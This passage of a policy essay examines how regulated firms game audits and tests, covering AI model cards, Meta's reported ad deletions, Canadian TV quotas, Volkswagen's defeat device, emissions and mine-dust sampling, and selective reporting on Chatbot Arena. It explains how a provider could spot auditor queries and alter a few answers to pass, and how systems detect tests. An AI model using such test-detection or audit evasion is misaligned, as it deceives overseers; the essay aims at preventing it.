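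Outsiders often can't check such answers. *Silent Updates* (2026) uses OpenAI's card for GPT-5 as an example. The 40-page card gives detailed safety scores but identifies the tested models only as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Customers who build on the model can select dated snapshots, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and an auditor can't tell which of these, if any, produced the scores. The model may not have changed between the test and the sale, but the auditor can't confirm this.

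### While outsiders study a system

After release, researchers can often choose when to study a system, but the company can still change it during the study. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some consenting Facebook users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one. Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that three months on the chronological feed had not measurably changed these users' political polarisation. Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking during the study, as an emergency measure around the election, and that this had reduced misinformation in people's feeds. The study had therefore compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that contained less misinformation than usual.

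*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites this study as a case in which an algorithm changed without notice while researchers were studying it. The original result may still be right for the feeds people had that autumn, but it is weak evidence about the ranked feed in ordinary months. The change may have affected the evidence, but there is no sign that Meta meant to influence the study. The change had another obvious purpose, since a platform has reason to limit misinformation during an election whether or not anyone is studying it.

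Meta runs a public library where regulators and researchers can search its advertisements by keyword. According to Godinot and colleagues' summary of a 2025 Reuters investigation, Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators were using to look for scams, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements the regulators would have found. Godinot and colleagues conclude that this created a false impression of compliance, and that Meta avoided both a crackdown and the cost of verifying advertisements systematically.

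If Reuters' account is right, Meta chose which scam advertisements to look for and delete based on what regulators searched for, so the regulators could learn little from their results about the scams that other searches would have found. Deleting a scam advertisement still protects the people who would otherwise have seen it, and regulators' searches are a sensible place to start looking. But this comes closer to evidence of intent than anything else described here, because what Meta searched for depended on who was looking. Meta didn't need to know any date in advance, because it could see the regulators' searches.

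A company that knows which queries come from an auditor may need to change only a few answers to alter the result of a check. Godinot and colleagues consider an auditor who tests whether a system gives favourable answers to two groups at similar rates, using 200 queries for each group. Changing one answer moves that group's rate by half a percentage point, so if the gap between the groups exceeds the permitted limit by one point, the company can pass by changing two answers. This is falsification rather than strategic timing, but both depend on telling the auditor from an ordinary user.

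### Five questions for any AI duty

The same few details determined how freely the developer could choose its timing in each of these cases. A rule-writer can check a draft duty for them by asking the five questions below.

| Question | What the answer should specify | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| What is checked? | The exact snapshot, plus the filters and instructions around it | GPT-5's card named a family of models but no dated snapshot |
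| When? | An event that the developer can't postpone by relabelling it, and whether internal use counts | Google's detailed report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was due only after the preview |
| By whom? | Who does the test, with how many days and what access, and who decides what to publish | OpenAI and Google have the final say over their cards |
| Who knows the date? | Who learns of the check beforehand, and who can see the queries while it runs | Meta reportedly saw what Japanese regulators were searching for |
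| What may change the next day? | Which changes the developer can make after the check, and whom it must tell | Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly between the final tests and release |

A rule might say, "Before releasing a new model, a developer shall have it independently tested for dangerous capabilities and publish the results." The phrase "a new model" doesn't specify which snapshot must be tested, and the developer could argue that an update to an old model isn't new. "Before releasing" leaves out internal use and perhaps previews. An evaluator with three days and a capped account would satisfy "independently tested", and a two-line summary six months later would satisfy "publish the results". The developer also knows the test date because it arranges the test, and the rule doesn't stop it from loosening a filter the next morning.

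A developer won't necessarily exploit these gaps, and closing all of them could make testing slow and expensive. A rule-writer who can't close every gap should start with the last two questions, because timing works only if the developer can both tell when someone is checking and change the system afterwards.

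## Setting content and disclosure duties so that they reach an audience

The Government of Canada's *Television Broadcasting Regulations, 1987* (1987) require a television station to log every programme it broadcasts, with its category and its start and end times. Within 30 days of the end of each month, the station must send the regulator the log and a signed certificate that it is accurate. It must also keep a recording of each broadcast for at least four weeks. These records leave no period unmonitored, so surprise inspections would add little. But a station can comply in full and still reach hardly anyone, because the rules measure hours of programmes and not how many people watch them.

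### How Canada narrowed its quotas

The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) requires stations to show a minimum share of Canadian programmes. The CRTC (1999) set its broadest quota, which covered the whole broadcast year, at 60% for private stations, and later reduced it to 55%. A broadcast day lasts at most 18 hours and has to fall between 6 am and 1 am, so a programme shown at 4 am doesn't count. But an hour at 10 am counted as much as an hour at 9 pm.

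A separate quota covers the evening, which the regulations define as 6 pm to midnight. The public broadcaster has to fill 60% of that time with Canadian programmes and private stations 50%, as the Government of Canada's pre-2017 text already required. A private station can fill its three hours by showing Canadian programmes, such as local news, from 6 to 8 pm and from 11 pm to midnight, and keep 8 to 11 pm for American shows. The share is an average over the year, so a station that falls short in November can make up for it in July.

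For drama, the CRTC tried to be more exact. *The Story So Far*, a 2009 history that the law firm McCarthy Tétrault wrote for organisations of Canadian actors, producers, directors and writers, describes what happened. In 1979, the CRTC made it a condition of the CTV network's licence to show 26 hours of new Canadian drama in the 1980–81 season and 39 in the next. It also expected, but didn't require, the programmes to be intended for peak viewing periods. CTV showed the required hours but didn't meet the expectation. In 1987, the CRTC therefore wrote the time into the licence, so that at most one hour a week of the required regular drama could run before 8 pm.

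The hour at which peak time begins also matters. In 1996, another network, Global, asked the CRTC to count 7 to 11 pm as peak time every day. The CRTC agreed for weekends but insisted on 8 pm for weekdays, because the largest audiences were available then. Three years later, it chose 7 to 11 pm on all seven days for a new quota, which required the largest station groups to show an average of eight hours a week of "priority" Canadian programmes from September 2000. The CRTC acknowledged that audiences were larger after 8 pm, but argued that the audience between 7 and 8 pm was also very significant and included many children and young people.

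The priority category covered drama, music, long documentaries, regional programmes and entertainment magazines. The CRTC left out news and sport because stations had commercial reasons to show them anyway. It also proposed a 150% time credit for certain new Canadian dramas, so a group that showed only those dramas could have met the eight-hour quota with five hours and 20 minutes a week.

### Robson Arms at half past ten on a Friday

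In June 2005, the CCAU, a coalition of unions in Canadian film and television, complained that stations were putting Canadian shows in the quieter parts of the peak period. Its example was *Robson Arms*, a half-hour drama set in Vancouver, which CTV scheduled for Fridays at 10:30 pm from late June through the summer. According to the CCAU's *Canadian shows are not making it on to “real” prime time*, the slot let CTV count the show towards its quota at a time when few Canadians watch television. The CCAU is an interested party because its members earn their living from such programmes, and so is the Writers Guild of Canada, which hosts the document.

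The CCAU defines "real" prime time as 8 to 10 pm, Sunday to Thursday, or ten hours a week. The CRTC's peak period covered 28 hours a week. A station group could therefore place all eight hours of its priority programmes in the 18 quieter hours and never use the ten most valuable ones.

The CCAU gives no viewing figures for the slot. Figures that the CRTC (2015) published ten years later suggest the complaint was partly right. In 2013–14, conventional stations had about five times as much viewing between 8 and 10 pm on weekdays as in any hour outside the evening, and two to four times as much between 10 and 11 pm. So viewing at 10:30 pm was well below the peak but far higher than in the afternoon. These are averages for weekdays across the whole year, and viewing on a Friday in July may well have been lower.

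CTV had an ordinary commercial reason to put the show there. A Canadian station can buy the right to air an American show at the same time as the American network. Canadian viewers of the American channel then see the Canadian station's version, with Canadian advertisements, so the station gets all the advertising revenue the show earns in Canada. This only works if the two broadcasts coincide, so the American network's schedule largely determines what a Canadian station shows in the middle of the evening. The CCAU itself calls these simulcasts the "backbone" of private broadcasting in Canada. Canadian drama was expensive, and in 1994 CTV told the CRTC that its regular drama series caused its largest losses on Canadian programming.

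So the slot isn't evidence that CTV wanted few people to see *Robson Arms*. The network would presumably have welcomed a large audience if it didn't have to give up an American hit to get it. A new drama may do better in summer, when it has less competition. The motive makes little difference to a rule-writer. The quota existed because broadcasters had commercial reasons to put Canadian drama in poor slots, and it still let them choose the slot within a 28-hour period.

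French-language television shows how much these incentives matter. Simulcasts don't affect it, and Canadian programmes are popular there, making up eight of the ten highest-rated shows in Quebec in 1997. When the CRTC reviewed its quotas in 2015, nobody asked it to remove the evening requirement for French-language stations.

### Why the full-year quota went

That review ended the quota for the broadcast year. The CRTC found from the stations' logs that well over half of Canadian programming was a repeat or came from another channel, and on some channels the share was over 90%. Stations were airing the required hours, but in the CRTC's view the repetition did little to serve the law's purposes. The CRTC kept the evening quota for conventional stations because most of their viewers watched then and simulcasts would continue to pull American shows into the evening.

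For specialty and pay channels, the CRTC instead dropped the evening quotas and set a standard quota of 35% for the whole day, applied as each licence came up for renewal. Viewing of these channels was less concentrated in the evening, and they often repeated the same programmes throughout the day. A time band is therefore useful only if the audience is much larger inside it than outside. It must also suit the people the duty is meant to serve. The CRTC noted that children's channels have different peak hours, and when it gave Global an 8 to 11 pm requirement in 1986, it exempted children's programmes.

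The full-year rule ended on September 1, 2017. As of mid-2026, the Government of Canada's regulations still required the public broadcaster to fill 60% of the evening with Canadian programmes and private stations to fill 50%. Only ethnic and remote stations had a rule covering the broadcast year. The requirement to show eight hours of priority programmes had ended earlier. By 2015, the CRTC's summary of its rules for conventional stations listed only the yearly and evening shares. A private station can therefore still comply without showing anything Canadian between 8 and 11 pm.

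### What a quota delivers in viewing

To see how much the choice of hours matters, suppose a channel broadcasts 18 hours a day, or 126 hours a week. The 35 peak hours draw 70% of its viewing, and the other 91 draw 30%. Assume viewing is spread evenly within each band and the audience for a slot doesn't depend on what is on.

A quota of 50% of all hours requires 63 hours of Canadian programmes. If the channel shows them all outside the peak, they fill 63 of the 91 off-peak hours and get 63/91 × 30%, or about 21%, of viewing. If the rule instead requires half of the hours in each band, the channel shows 17.5 hours in the peak and 45.5 outside it. The total is still 63 hours, but the programmes now get 35% + 15% = 50% of viewing.

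| Rule | Canadian hours a week | Lowest possible share of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all hours | 63 | 21% |
| Half of peak hours only | 17.5 | 35% |
| Half of peak hours and half of other hours | 63 | 50% |

A quota for peak hours alone delivers more viewing than one for the whole week, and requires little more than a quarter of the hours. In the 2015 review, Bell, which owns CTV, proposed keeping a 50% quota for local stations' whole schedule with no separate evening quota, as in the table's top row. The CRTC chose something like the middle row, which also costs stations less than a double quota, but it gave up any guarantee of Canadian programmes in the daytime.

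Some hours within a band also draw fewer viewers than others, as the *Robson Arms* case showed. Suppose that 20 of the 35 peak hours draw 50% of the week's viewing and the other 15 draw only 20%. A channel that must fill half of the peak with required content can use all 15 weaker hours and just 2.5 of the strong ones. Those 17.5 hours then get about 26% of the week's viewing, instead of the 35% they would get if spread evenly across the peak. Narrowing the band to the 20 strong hours would prevent this, but it would leave the channel less freedom where its revenue is highest. Shortening the averaging period is a less burdensome correction. The old full-year rule let the CRTC apply the quota to a six-month period as well, which limits how much of it a station can leave for the summer.

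### Weighting hours by their audience

Instead of using bands, a regulator could weight each hour by how many people usually watch then. In the example, a peak hour draws 2% of the week's viewing and any other hour about a third of 1%. If each point stands for 1% of usual viewing and the rule requires 50 points, the channel can show Canadian programmes in 25 peak hours, or in all 91 quiet hours (30 points) and ten peak hours (20 points). It no longer gains anything by choosing quiet hours. The regulator should base the weights on the previous year's viewing across all channels, so that no channel can change them much through its own schedule.

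Weighting programmes by the audience they actually get would serve the quota's purpose better, but broadcasters don't control ratings. Suppose that Canadian programmes draw 60% of the viewers that American ones would draw in the same slot. A channel that gives Canadian programmes half of each band then gets only 37.5% of its viewing from them (30 of every 80 viewers). To reach half of its viewing, it would have to give them 62.5% of its hours. If a rival launched a hit opposite its best Canadian drama, the channel could miss the target without having changed anything.

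The gap between Canadian and foreign drama can be far wider than that. In autumn 2002, Canadian drama accounted for 5% of drama viewing on private English-language stations, according to CRTC figures quoted by McCarthy Tétrault. A duty based on ratings would have penalised stations for a problem partly outside their control and pushed them towards whatever cheap Canadian programmes drew the most viewers, such as entertainment magazines.

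Another drawback of rules based on audience size is that someone has to measure the audience, while fixed time bands need only the logs that stations already send in. In a notice about drama, the CRTC (2004) was considering which audience measurement tools would be fairest for judging the success of individual programmes. By 2015, it wanted the industry to build a measurement system using set-top box data, partly because small and niche channels might have no meaningful audience figures. Such a system also has to protect viewers' privacy.

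Weighting the slot is fairer than weighting the programme, because it holds a broadcaster responsible only for what it controls. The regulator can still collect actual ratings to check whether the weights are right and whether people want to watch the programmes the quota produces.

### Repeats and spending

Even in a good slot, a quota counted in hours can be filled with very little material. A channel required to show 63 hours a week could make nine hours of programmes and show each of them seven times. If only the first two showings counted, it would need 31.5 hours of programmes. The CRTC set stricter limits on repeats in the 1980s. From 1987, Global had to show 200 hours a year of new, first-run Canadian programmes in certain categories, and the CRTC expected original episodes to make up more than 70% of CTV's regular Canadian drama.

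The 1999 policy, by contrast, proposed giving the drama credit for every showing within two years of a programme's first broadcast. This has some merit because repeats reach people who missed the first showing and help pay for an expensive production. Limiting how many showings count keeps some of this benefit, which a first-run rule removes. The limit matters more when old programmes keep their status. Under regulations that the CRTC proposed to bring into force in September 2026, programmes that qualified as Canadian under the old definition would still qualify under the new one.

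A regulator can also require broadcasters to spend money on programmes. A broadcaster can't meet this duty just by airing something at four in the morning, and one that has paid a lot for a drama has a reason to look for viewers. But the duty doesn't guarantee an audience. During the 2015 review, the Writers Guild opposed relying on spending alone because it expected fewer but more expensive shows and a shrinking pool of talent.

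Canada dropped its spending duty for conventional television in 2000, and what stations spent afterwards gives some idea of the duty's effect. English-language stations spent $366.8 million on Canadian programmes in 1999 and $449.3 million in 2008, almost no change after inflation. They spent nearly the same amount on foreign programmes as on Canadian ones in 1999, but their foreign spending rose to $739.7 million by 2008. McCarthy Tétrault presents this as the outcome the CRTC had feared when it first imposed spending duties. That is plausible, but the firm was writing for people who wanted those duties back, and there is no comparison with similar stations that kept them. Competition for American shows could have pushed up foreign spending even with the duty in place.

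Broadcasters can also time their spending by postponing it from one year to the next. CTV's 1994 licence limited this. The network could spend up to 5% less than required in any year except the last, but it had to make up the whole shortfall the following year and meet the total requirement over the licence period. This left room for productions that ran late without letting shortfalls accumulate.

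In May 2026, the CRTC (2026) announced a new spending framework for groups with at least $25 million in annual Canadian broadcasting revenue. Private Canadian broadcasters will have to spend 25% of that revenue on Canadian programming, and streaming services will have to spend 15%. Until now, the largest Canadian broadcasting groups have had to spend 30% to 45%. Large broadcasters will have to spend at least 15% of the required amount on news. The percentages will bind each company only after further proceedings. According to CP24's *CRTC triples streamers financial contributions to Canadian content* (2026), the regulator could not say exactly when the rules will be enforceable.

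The framework also restricts what counts as new. For their French-language services, large broadcasters must devote 75% of required spending to original first-run French-language programmes, and dubbed programmes don't qualify. If two companies make a programme together, both may claim it as first-run. This encourages cooperation, but adding up the companies' reports would overstate the number of new programmes.

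### Prominence when there is no schedule

Viewers choose when to watch a streaming service, so it has no peak hours. Its equivalent of a late-night slot is the bottom of a menu, or a page that people find only by searching. A quota that covered only the catalogue would have the same weakness as the old quota for the broadcast year, because the service could stock hundreds of Canadian films and never show them to anyone.

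In a second policy published on the same day, the CRTC (2026) addressed this with a duty of "discoverability", which requires Canadian programmes to be available and visible even to people who aren't looking for them. Services should include them in general categories and recommendations, not only in a special Canadian section, and present them fairly in relation to other programmes, including the platform's own.

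Services will have to measure how available and prominent Canadian programmes are and how people respond to them. The CRTC's examples include impressions, meaning the number of times the service displays a programme to a user, and the share of impressions that lead to a click. The CRTC also suggests targets for viewing. Impressions are a better basis for a binding duty than viewing, just as slots are better than ratings, because the service controls what it displays but not what users watch.

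The CRTC has not set common targets, because there is no widely accepted way to measure visibility. Each service is to propose commitments suited to its business and establish a baseline, and the CRTC expects to hold its first general review after three years of measurement. Foreign streaming companies generally opposed detailed obligations and said that they already make Canadian content easy to find. Several companies and organisations also told the CRTC that they don't receive accurate data on which programmes are officially Canadian, so some decide for themselves which to promote as Canadian. A service could therefore unintentionally report many impressions for programmes that don't qualify.

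A service that knows this year's figures will be the baseline for its future target has a reason to display fewer Canadian programmes this year. A regulator can reduce that incentive by asking for data from before it announced the policy, or by comparing similar services with each other.

### Warnings and safety reports

Safety warnings and reports on new products are also meant to reach people, and a company can publish them when few are paying attention. Unlike a television programme, a document stays available after publication, so a reader who misses it on Friday evening can still find it on Monday. But a late or badly timed document cannot inform decisions that people have already made.

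Suppose 10,000 customers buy a product in its first eight weeks, 4,000 of them in the first two. If the safety report comes out two weeks after launch, at most 6,000 can read it before they buy, however prominently the company presents it. The other 4,000 can still stop using the product, but by then they may have paid for it or built their work around it. The model card for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came out about three weeks after launch, too late for the earliest users to read before they started using the model.

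A warning published late on a Friday may reach fewer journalists and doctors than one published on Tuesday morning, but waiting can also do harm. For example, if 50,000 patients take a medicine that seriously harms one in 100,000 of them each day, holding back a warning from Friday to Monday exposes them all for three more days and causes 1.5 additional cases on average. Publishing on Friday would do equal harm if it caused 5,000 patients to hear about the danger a month later than they otherwise would (5,000 × 30/100,000 = 1.5 cases). Nobody is likely to know the real numbers in time to choose the better day. The company can avoid the choice by publishing at once and repeating the warning on Monday morning.

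Warnings can cluster on Fridays without anyone wanting to bury them, because work due "this week" is often finished on Friday. When a regulator issues the warning, the firm can influence the date only indirectly, if at all, for example by how quickly it agrees to the wording. Investigating that influence would require the dates of drafts and replies as well as the publication date. Investigators would also need to compare warnings of similar seriousness, because urgent ones may come out on whatever day the danger is discovered.

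A disclosure duty could take the following form, with details that a rule-writer would adapt to the industry:

> The company shall publish the full safety report no later than when anyone outside the company can first use the product, including in a preview or trial. It shall publish the report on the regulator's public register between 9 am and 3 pm on a working day, with the most serious findings on the first page. It shall announce the publication date and time there at least two working days in advance. If delay could expose anyone to serious harm, the company shall publish a warning immediately and repeat it at 9 am on the next working day.

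With "no later than", the regulator can check whether a report was late by comparing two recorded times, much as the CRTC can check the evening quota from a station's log without audience data. A phrase like "promptly after release" would leave the company and the regulator to argue about every case. Because the rule includes previews and trials, the company can't postpone the duty by calling the release something else. But it also has to finish the report before even a small trial, so a rule-writer may want to accept a shorter report for trials with few participants.

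Publishing reports in a fixed place serves the same purpose as prominence rules for streaming. Readers know where to look, and the company can't move an unwelcome report to an obscure page of its website. A register should also keep earlier versions, so that anyone can see what the company changed and when. Requiring the most serious findings on the first page keeps them from being buried in an annex that few people read, although the company still decides which findings are most serious. A regulator can check that decision in a sample of reports, just as it can check whether a drama that a station logged as new had already been on television.

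Advance notice lets journalists and researchers set time aside, but if companies give it only for bad news, the notice itself would alarm customers and move the share price. If every safety report requires the same two days' notice, no one can infer the contents from the announcement. But the company can still pick a day when it expects bigger news elsewhere. A rule could remove that choice by fixing publication days in advance, say every second Tuesday, though a product that was ready on Wednesday would then have to wait almost two weeks, which is a long delay to accept for somewhat more attention.

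The draft doesn't require a minimum number of readers for the report, because a company controls when and where it publishes and how clearly it writes, but not whether anyone is interested. A regulator could reasonably require the company to report how often people opened the document. If hardly anyone does, the regulator may need to put the warning where users will see it anyway, such as on the packaging or on the screen that appears when they first switch the product on.

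## Fixing the conditions under which a test counts

A company can deliver a safety report to every customer on time and still have run the test under unusually easy conditions. A diesel car emits less on a gentle drive, a coal mine is less dusty when it produces less, and a chatbot gives fewer dangerous answers when all its filters are on. A company that chooses the test conditions, or waits for favourable ones, can therefore pass an accurate test but do worse in normal use. Rule-writers can limit this by defining which conditions count. American and European regulators have had to do so for cars, chimneys and coal mines, and many of their solutions would suit AI tests.

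### Cars that recognised the laboratory

Official emissions tests traditionally take place in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, instead measured three diesel cars on the road, using portable instruments on five routes in California. Two of the cars also took the official US test in a state laboratory, and both stayed below the limit for nitrogen oxides. On the road, one of them emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car mostly met the limit, but emitted about ten times the limit on a hilly rural route.

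The team had ruled out some innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code, and their engines were warm during the road tests, which usually means lower emissions than after a cold start. But the team had tested only three cars and limited its conclusions to them. One of the two cars with high emissions met the limit on flat stretches of motorway in cruise control. The team had therefore shown that the laboratory result didn't represent emissions on the road, but had not established what caused the difference.

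WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two cars as Volkswagens. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company had sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that turned the emission controls fully on only during a test. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the agency's explanation that the software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, which together matched the official procedure. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* (2017) records that Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to three felonies, including conspiracy to defraud the United States. The plea established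 that the company had intended to cheat, which road measurements could not have shown.

Such software was already illegal. ICCT (2016), the non-profit that commissioned the road tests, quotes the 2007 European definition of a "defeat device". It covers any part of the design that senses speed, temperature or anything else in order to change how the emission controls work, if this makes them less effective in conditions a driver could reasonably expect in everyday use. The ban was broad enough, but a regulator that tested cars only in the laboratory couldn't detect violations.

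The European Union had been working on a road test since January 2011, well before the scandal, because diesel cars were emitting too much in ordinary traffic. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) introduced the procedure, which used portable instruments and required cars to stay within emission limits. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) set the numerical values of those limits, to restrict emissions under all normal conditions of use. Regulators first used the road test only for monitoring, then made it binding for new models and later for new cars. This gave manufacturers time to adapt, but it also meant that a bad result had no consequences at first.

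A road test covers a wider range of temperatures, hills and traffic than the laboratory does, so a manufacturer can't prepare a car for one known sequence. The range still needs limits, because otherwise a tester could get almost any result by driving very gently or very aggressively. Even with limits, no two trips are the same, so cars are harder to compare. Europe kept the laboratory test for comparing cars and added the road test.

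### Chimneys at full load

In the United States, a factory may have to test its chimney emissions when it starts operating, and that test can be the only one for a long time. The firm usually gives the regulator 30 or 60 days' notice so that an official can attend. It therefore knows the date in advance, and how informative the result is depends on the conditions that day. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) lets the EPA specify those conditions, based on the plant's "representative performance".

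The EPA's nonbinding *Clean Air Act National Stack Testing Guidance* (2009) interprets "representative" strictly. Because the law requires plants to meet their limits continuously, the EPA recommends testing under the expected operating conditions that are hardest for the pollution controls, however rare, as long as they are safe. A plant that sometimes runs at full capacity on its dirtiest fuel should generally be tested that way.

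The conditions under which a limit is hardest to meet depend on what it measures. Full capacity is usually hardest when the law limits the amount of pollution leaving the chimney. If the law requires a filter to remove 98% of a pollutant, a light load may be harder. Suppose a filter always lets 5 milligrams through. It removes 99.5% of the 1,000 milligrams that enter at full capacity but only 95% of the 100 that enter at a light load, so a test at full capacity would miss the failure.

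Many boilers regularly blow soot off their internal surfaces, which temporarily makes the exhaust dirtier. In its guidance, the EPA also considers it wrong to stop doing this for a test. A plant may tune its burner or change its filter bags before the test, but it should record these adjustments in the test plan unless they are part of normal scheduled maintenance.

Under the guidance, if a plant stops a test because it is exceeding the limit, regulators should record the test as a failure and seek penalties, and they can use any credible evidence from the unfinished test. They should also examine postponements closely, in case the plant was avoiding a documented violation. Some delays have a good reason. For example, a new plant that can't yet reach full production would get a meaningless result, so the regulator may allow more time, although the plant has still missed its deadline. A plant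 that asks for more time because it expects to fail is in breach of both the duty to test and the emission limit.

If the plant later operates under different conditions, it doesn't automatically have to retest, but regulators can restrict it to the production level at which it passed. A plant that chose a level that made the test easy to pass would then have to keep to that level.

### Coal dust on a slow shift

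American coal mines must keep the average concentration of fine dust during each shift at or below 1.5 milligrams per cubic metre of air. Operators take the required samples themselves and can lower the reading by cutting less coal that day. Regulators therefore accept samples only from a "normal production shift", a term whose definition has changed.

Under the old definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a shift counted as normal if a unit of mining equipment produced at least half of its average output in the last set of five valid samples. Low output during one set of samples therefore lowered the minimum for the next. A unit that usually produced 1,000 tonnes a shift could have taken one set of samples at 500 tonnes, the next at 250 and the one after that at 125, whether or not any mine did this.

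In 2014, the Mine Safety and Health Administration's rule *Lowering Miners' Exposure to Respirable Coal Mine Dust* redefined the term. Output must now reach 80% of the average over the last 30 production shifts, whether or not the mine sampled them, according to eCFR's *Mandatory Health Standards—Underground Coal Mines*. The unit in the example would have to produce 800 tonnes on its first sampled shift. Each slow shift would lower the average slightly, so the minimum could fall to about 711 tonnes by the fifteenth shift, but it would recover once the unit returned to full production.

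The mine operator has to sample consecutive normal shifts each quarter until it has 15 valid samples, so it can't pick 15 quiet days spread over three months. The sampling device runs for the whole shift on the miner whose job is dustiest. At surface mines, according to the eCFR, a shift isn't normal if rain suppresses the dust enough to lower the readings measurably.

Regulators may discard a sample if production during the shift was too low, unless the sample exceeds the limit by at least 0.1 milligrams. Low production makes the limit easier to meet, so passing on a slow shift is weak evidence about normal shifts, but exceeding the limit suggests that normal shifts are worse. The exception also prevents a mine from getting rid of a bad reading by arguing that the shift wasn't normal.

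Since February 2016, mines have had to use continuous personal dust monitors for the quarterly samples in the dustiest jobs. The monitors show the dust concentration while the miner is still working, and a trained person has to check them at least once in the middle of the shift. This protects miners better than a result that comes after they have breathed the dust. But the operator can also see during the test whether it is going badly, in time to improve the ventilation or slow down, though the 80% rule limits how far it can slow down.

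The required sampling for a given job uses the monitors on only 60 shifts a year, in four sets of 15. If a unit works 500 shifts a year, that leaves 88% of them unmeasured.

### Five attempts and one result

Fixing the conditions doesn't help much if the actor can repeat the test and choose which result to report. AI tests are especially prone to this because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and running a test again may cost little.

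Suppose a system passes a safety test 30% of the time, and the developer may run the test five times and report one result. If the runs are independent, the chance of failing all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the developer can report a pass about 83% of the time. With ten runs, this rises to about 97%.

If a developer can run a test five times and report only the best result, a pass is almost worthless as evidence. On a single run, a system that passes 90% of the time is three times as likely to pass as one that passes 30% of the time. On the best of five, the better system almost always passes, but the worse one also passes 83% of the time. The same five runs are far more informative if the developer must report them all and pass at least four, because the better system then succeeds 92% of the time and the worse one only 3%.

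A well-known dispute about selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score on a public leaderboard. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that developers could test several unreleased versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge.

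To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. They scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper also simulates testing many versions, but it reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

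LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, and that its own analysis gave a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This gain shrinks as new votes arrive. LMArena also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test such models if there was capacity.

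LMArena is right that chance can explain the 17-point difference. Each score has a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so two scores for the same model would differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is not unusual. But because scores vary this much, entering the same model twice and publishing the better score would gain about 6 points on average.

New votes correct the error because luck in the earlier votes doesn't affect them. If a score based on 3,000 votes has an 11-point error, adding 3,000 new votes cuts the error to roughly 5.5 points, and counting only the new votes removes it. LMArena also argued that private tests help developers find their best model, which is a benefit if they release that model. But in 2025, Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

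The rules on this have since changed. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the April 2026 policy of the renamed site, requires a developer that wants a score before a model's public release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the developer releases a different one, Arena removes the model until Arena retests it. The April policy also let developers choose the instructions given to a public model during the test. The site's current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer mentions that option.

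Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. It marks scores from private testing as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release, and it keeps a public list of the models it has retired. But developers can still test several private versions and withdraw them without anyone having to publish the scores. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit developers to, for example, three private versions at a time. The current policy reduces the effect of selection on the final score, but it doesn't show readers how many versions a developer tried.

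### Clauses for an AI test

A rule-writer could combine these remedies in a specification like this one:

> 1. The report shall identify the snapshot by its hash and list its safeguards, system prompt, tools and computing budget for each task.
> 2. Testers shall test the configuration that users will get. When measuring what the model is capable of, they shall also test it with the safeguards removed and with the best tools and largest computing budget that a user could obtain.
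> 3. Testers shall have at least 20 working days of access, with enough queries to finish the planned tests.
> 4. Before the first run, the developer shall enter the snapshot, configurations, tasks, number of runs and pass mark in a register that the regulator controls.
> 5. The report shall include every run, including abandoned ones, with the reason for stopping. A run stopped because it is going badly counts as a failure.
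> 6. A failure under easier conditions than those registered counts, but a pass does not.
> 7. The developer shall not build in anything that detects a test and changes the system's safeguards or answers in response.

The system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Adding an instruction to be cautious during a test would be much like tuning a burner before a chimney test. Tools let a model search the web or run code, for example, and the computing budget limits how much work it can do on a task. Since business customers often write their own system prompts, "the configuration that users will get" may have to include both the default and the most permissive version on sale.

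Tests with the safeguards on and tests with them removed measure different things. If a filter blocks every answer about making a pathogen, the test shows that the filter works, but not what someone could learn from the model by getting past it. The hardest test conditions depend on what is being measured. A developer that wants to show good behaviour benefits from strict safeguards, while one that wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill benefits from weak tools and a small budget. For example, a model that succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, so a test that allows only one attempt would greatly understate what a patient attacker could do.

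An unprotected version is dangerous if it leaks, so the developer should be able to restrict it to vetted testers and secure computers. OpenAI and Google already give some evaluators models with safeguards removed or switched off, so this clause would extend an existing practice. The 20 days in the third clause come from the evaluators' voluntary standard. A rule-writer could allow less time for a minor update.

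The fourth and fifth clauses should cover only tests whose results the developer uses to show compliance. A developer may run thousands of other tests while building a model, and having to publish them all would discourage it from looking for faults. The developer can still rehearse in private and register the official test when it feels ready. If rehearsing leads it to fix a fault, everyone benefits, and a system that merely got lucky in rehearsal still has only a 30% chance of passing the official test. Testers also need freedom to follow up surprises, as long as the report labels this work as unplanned.

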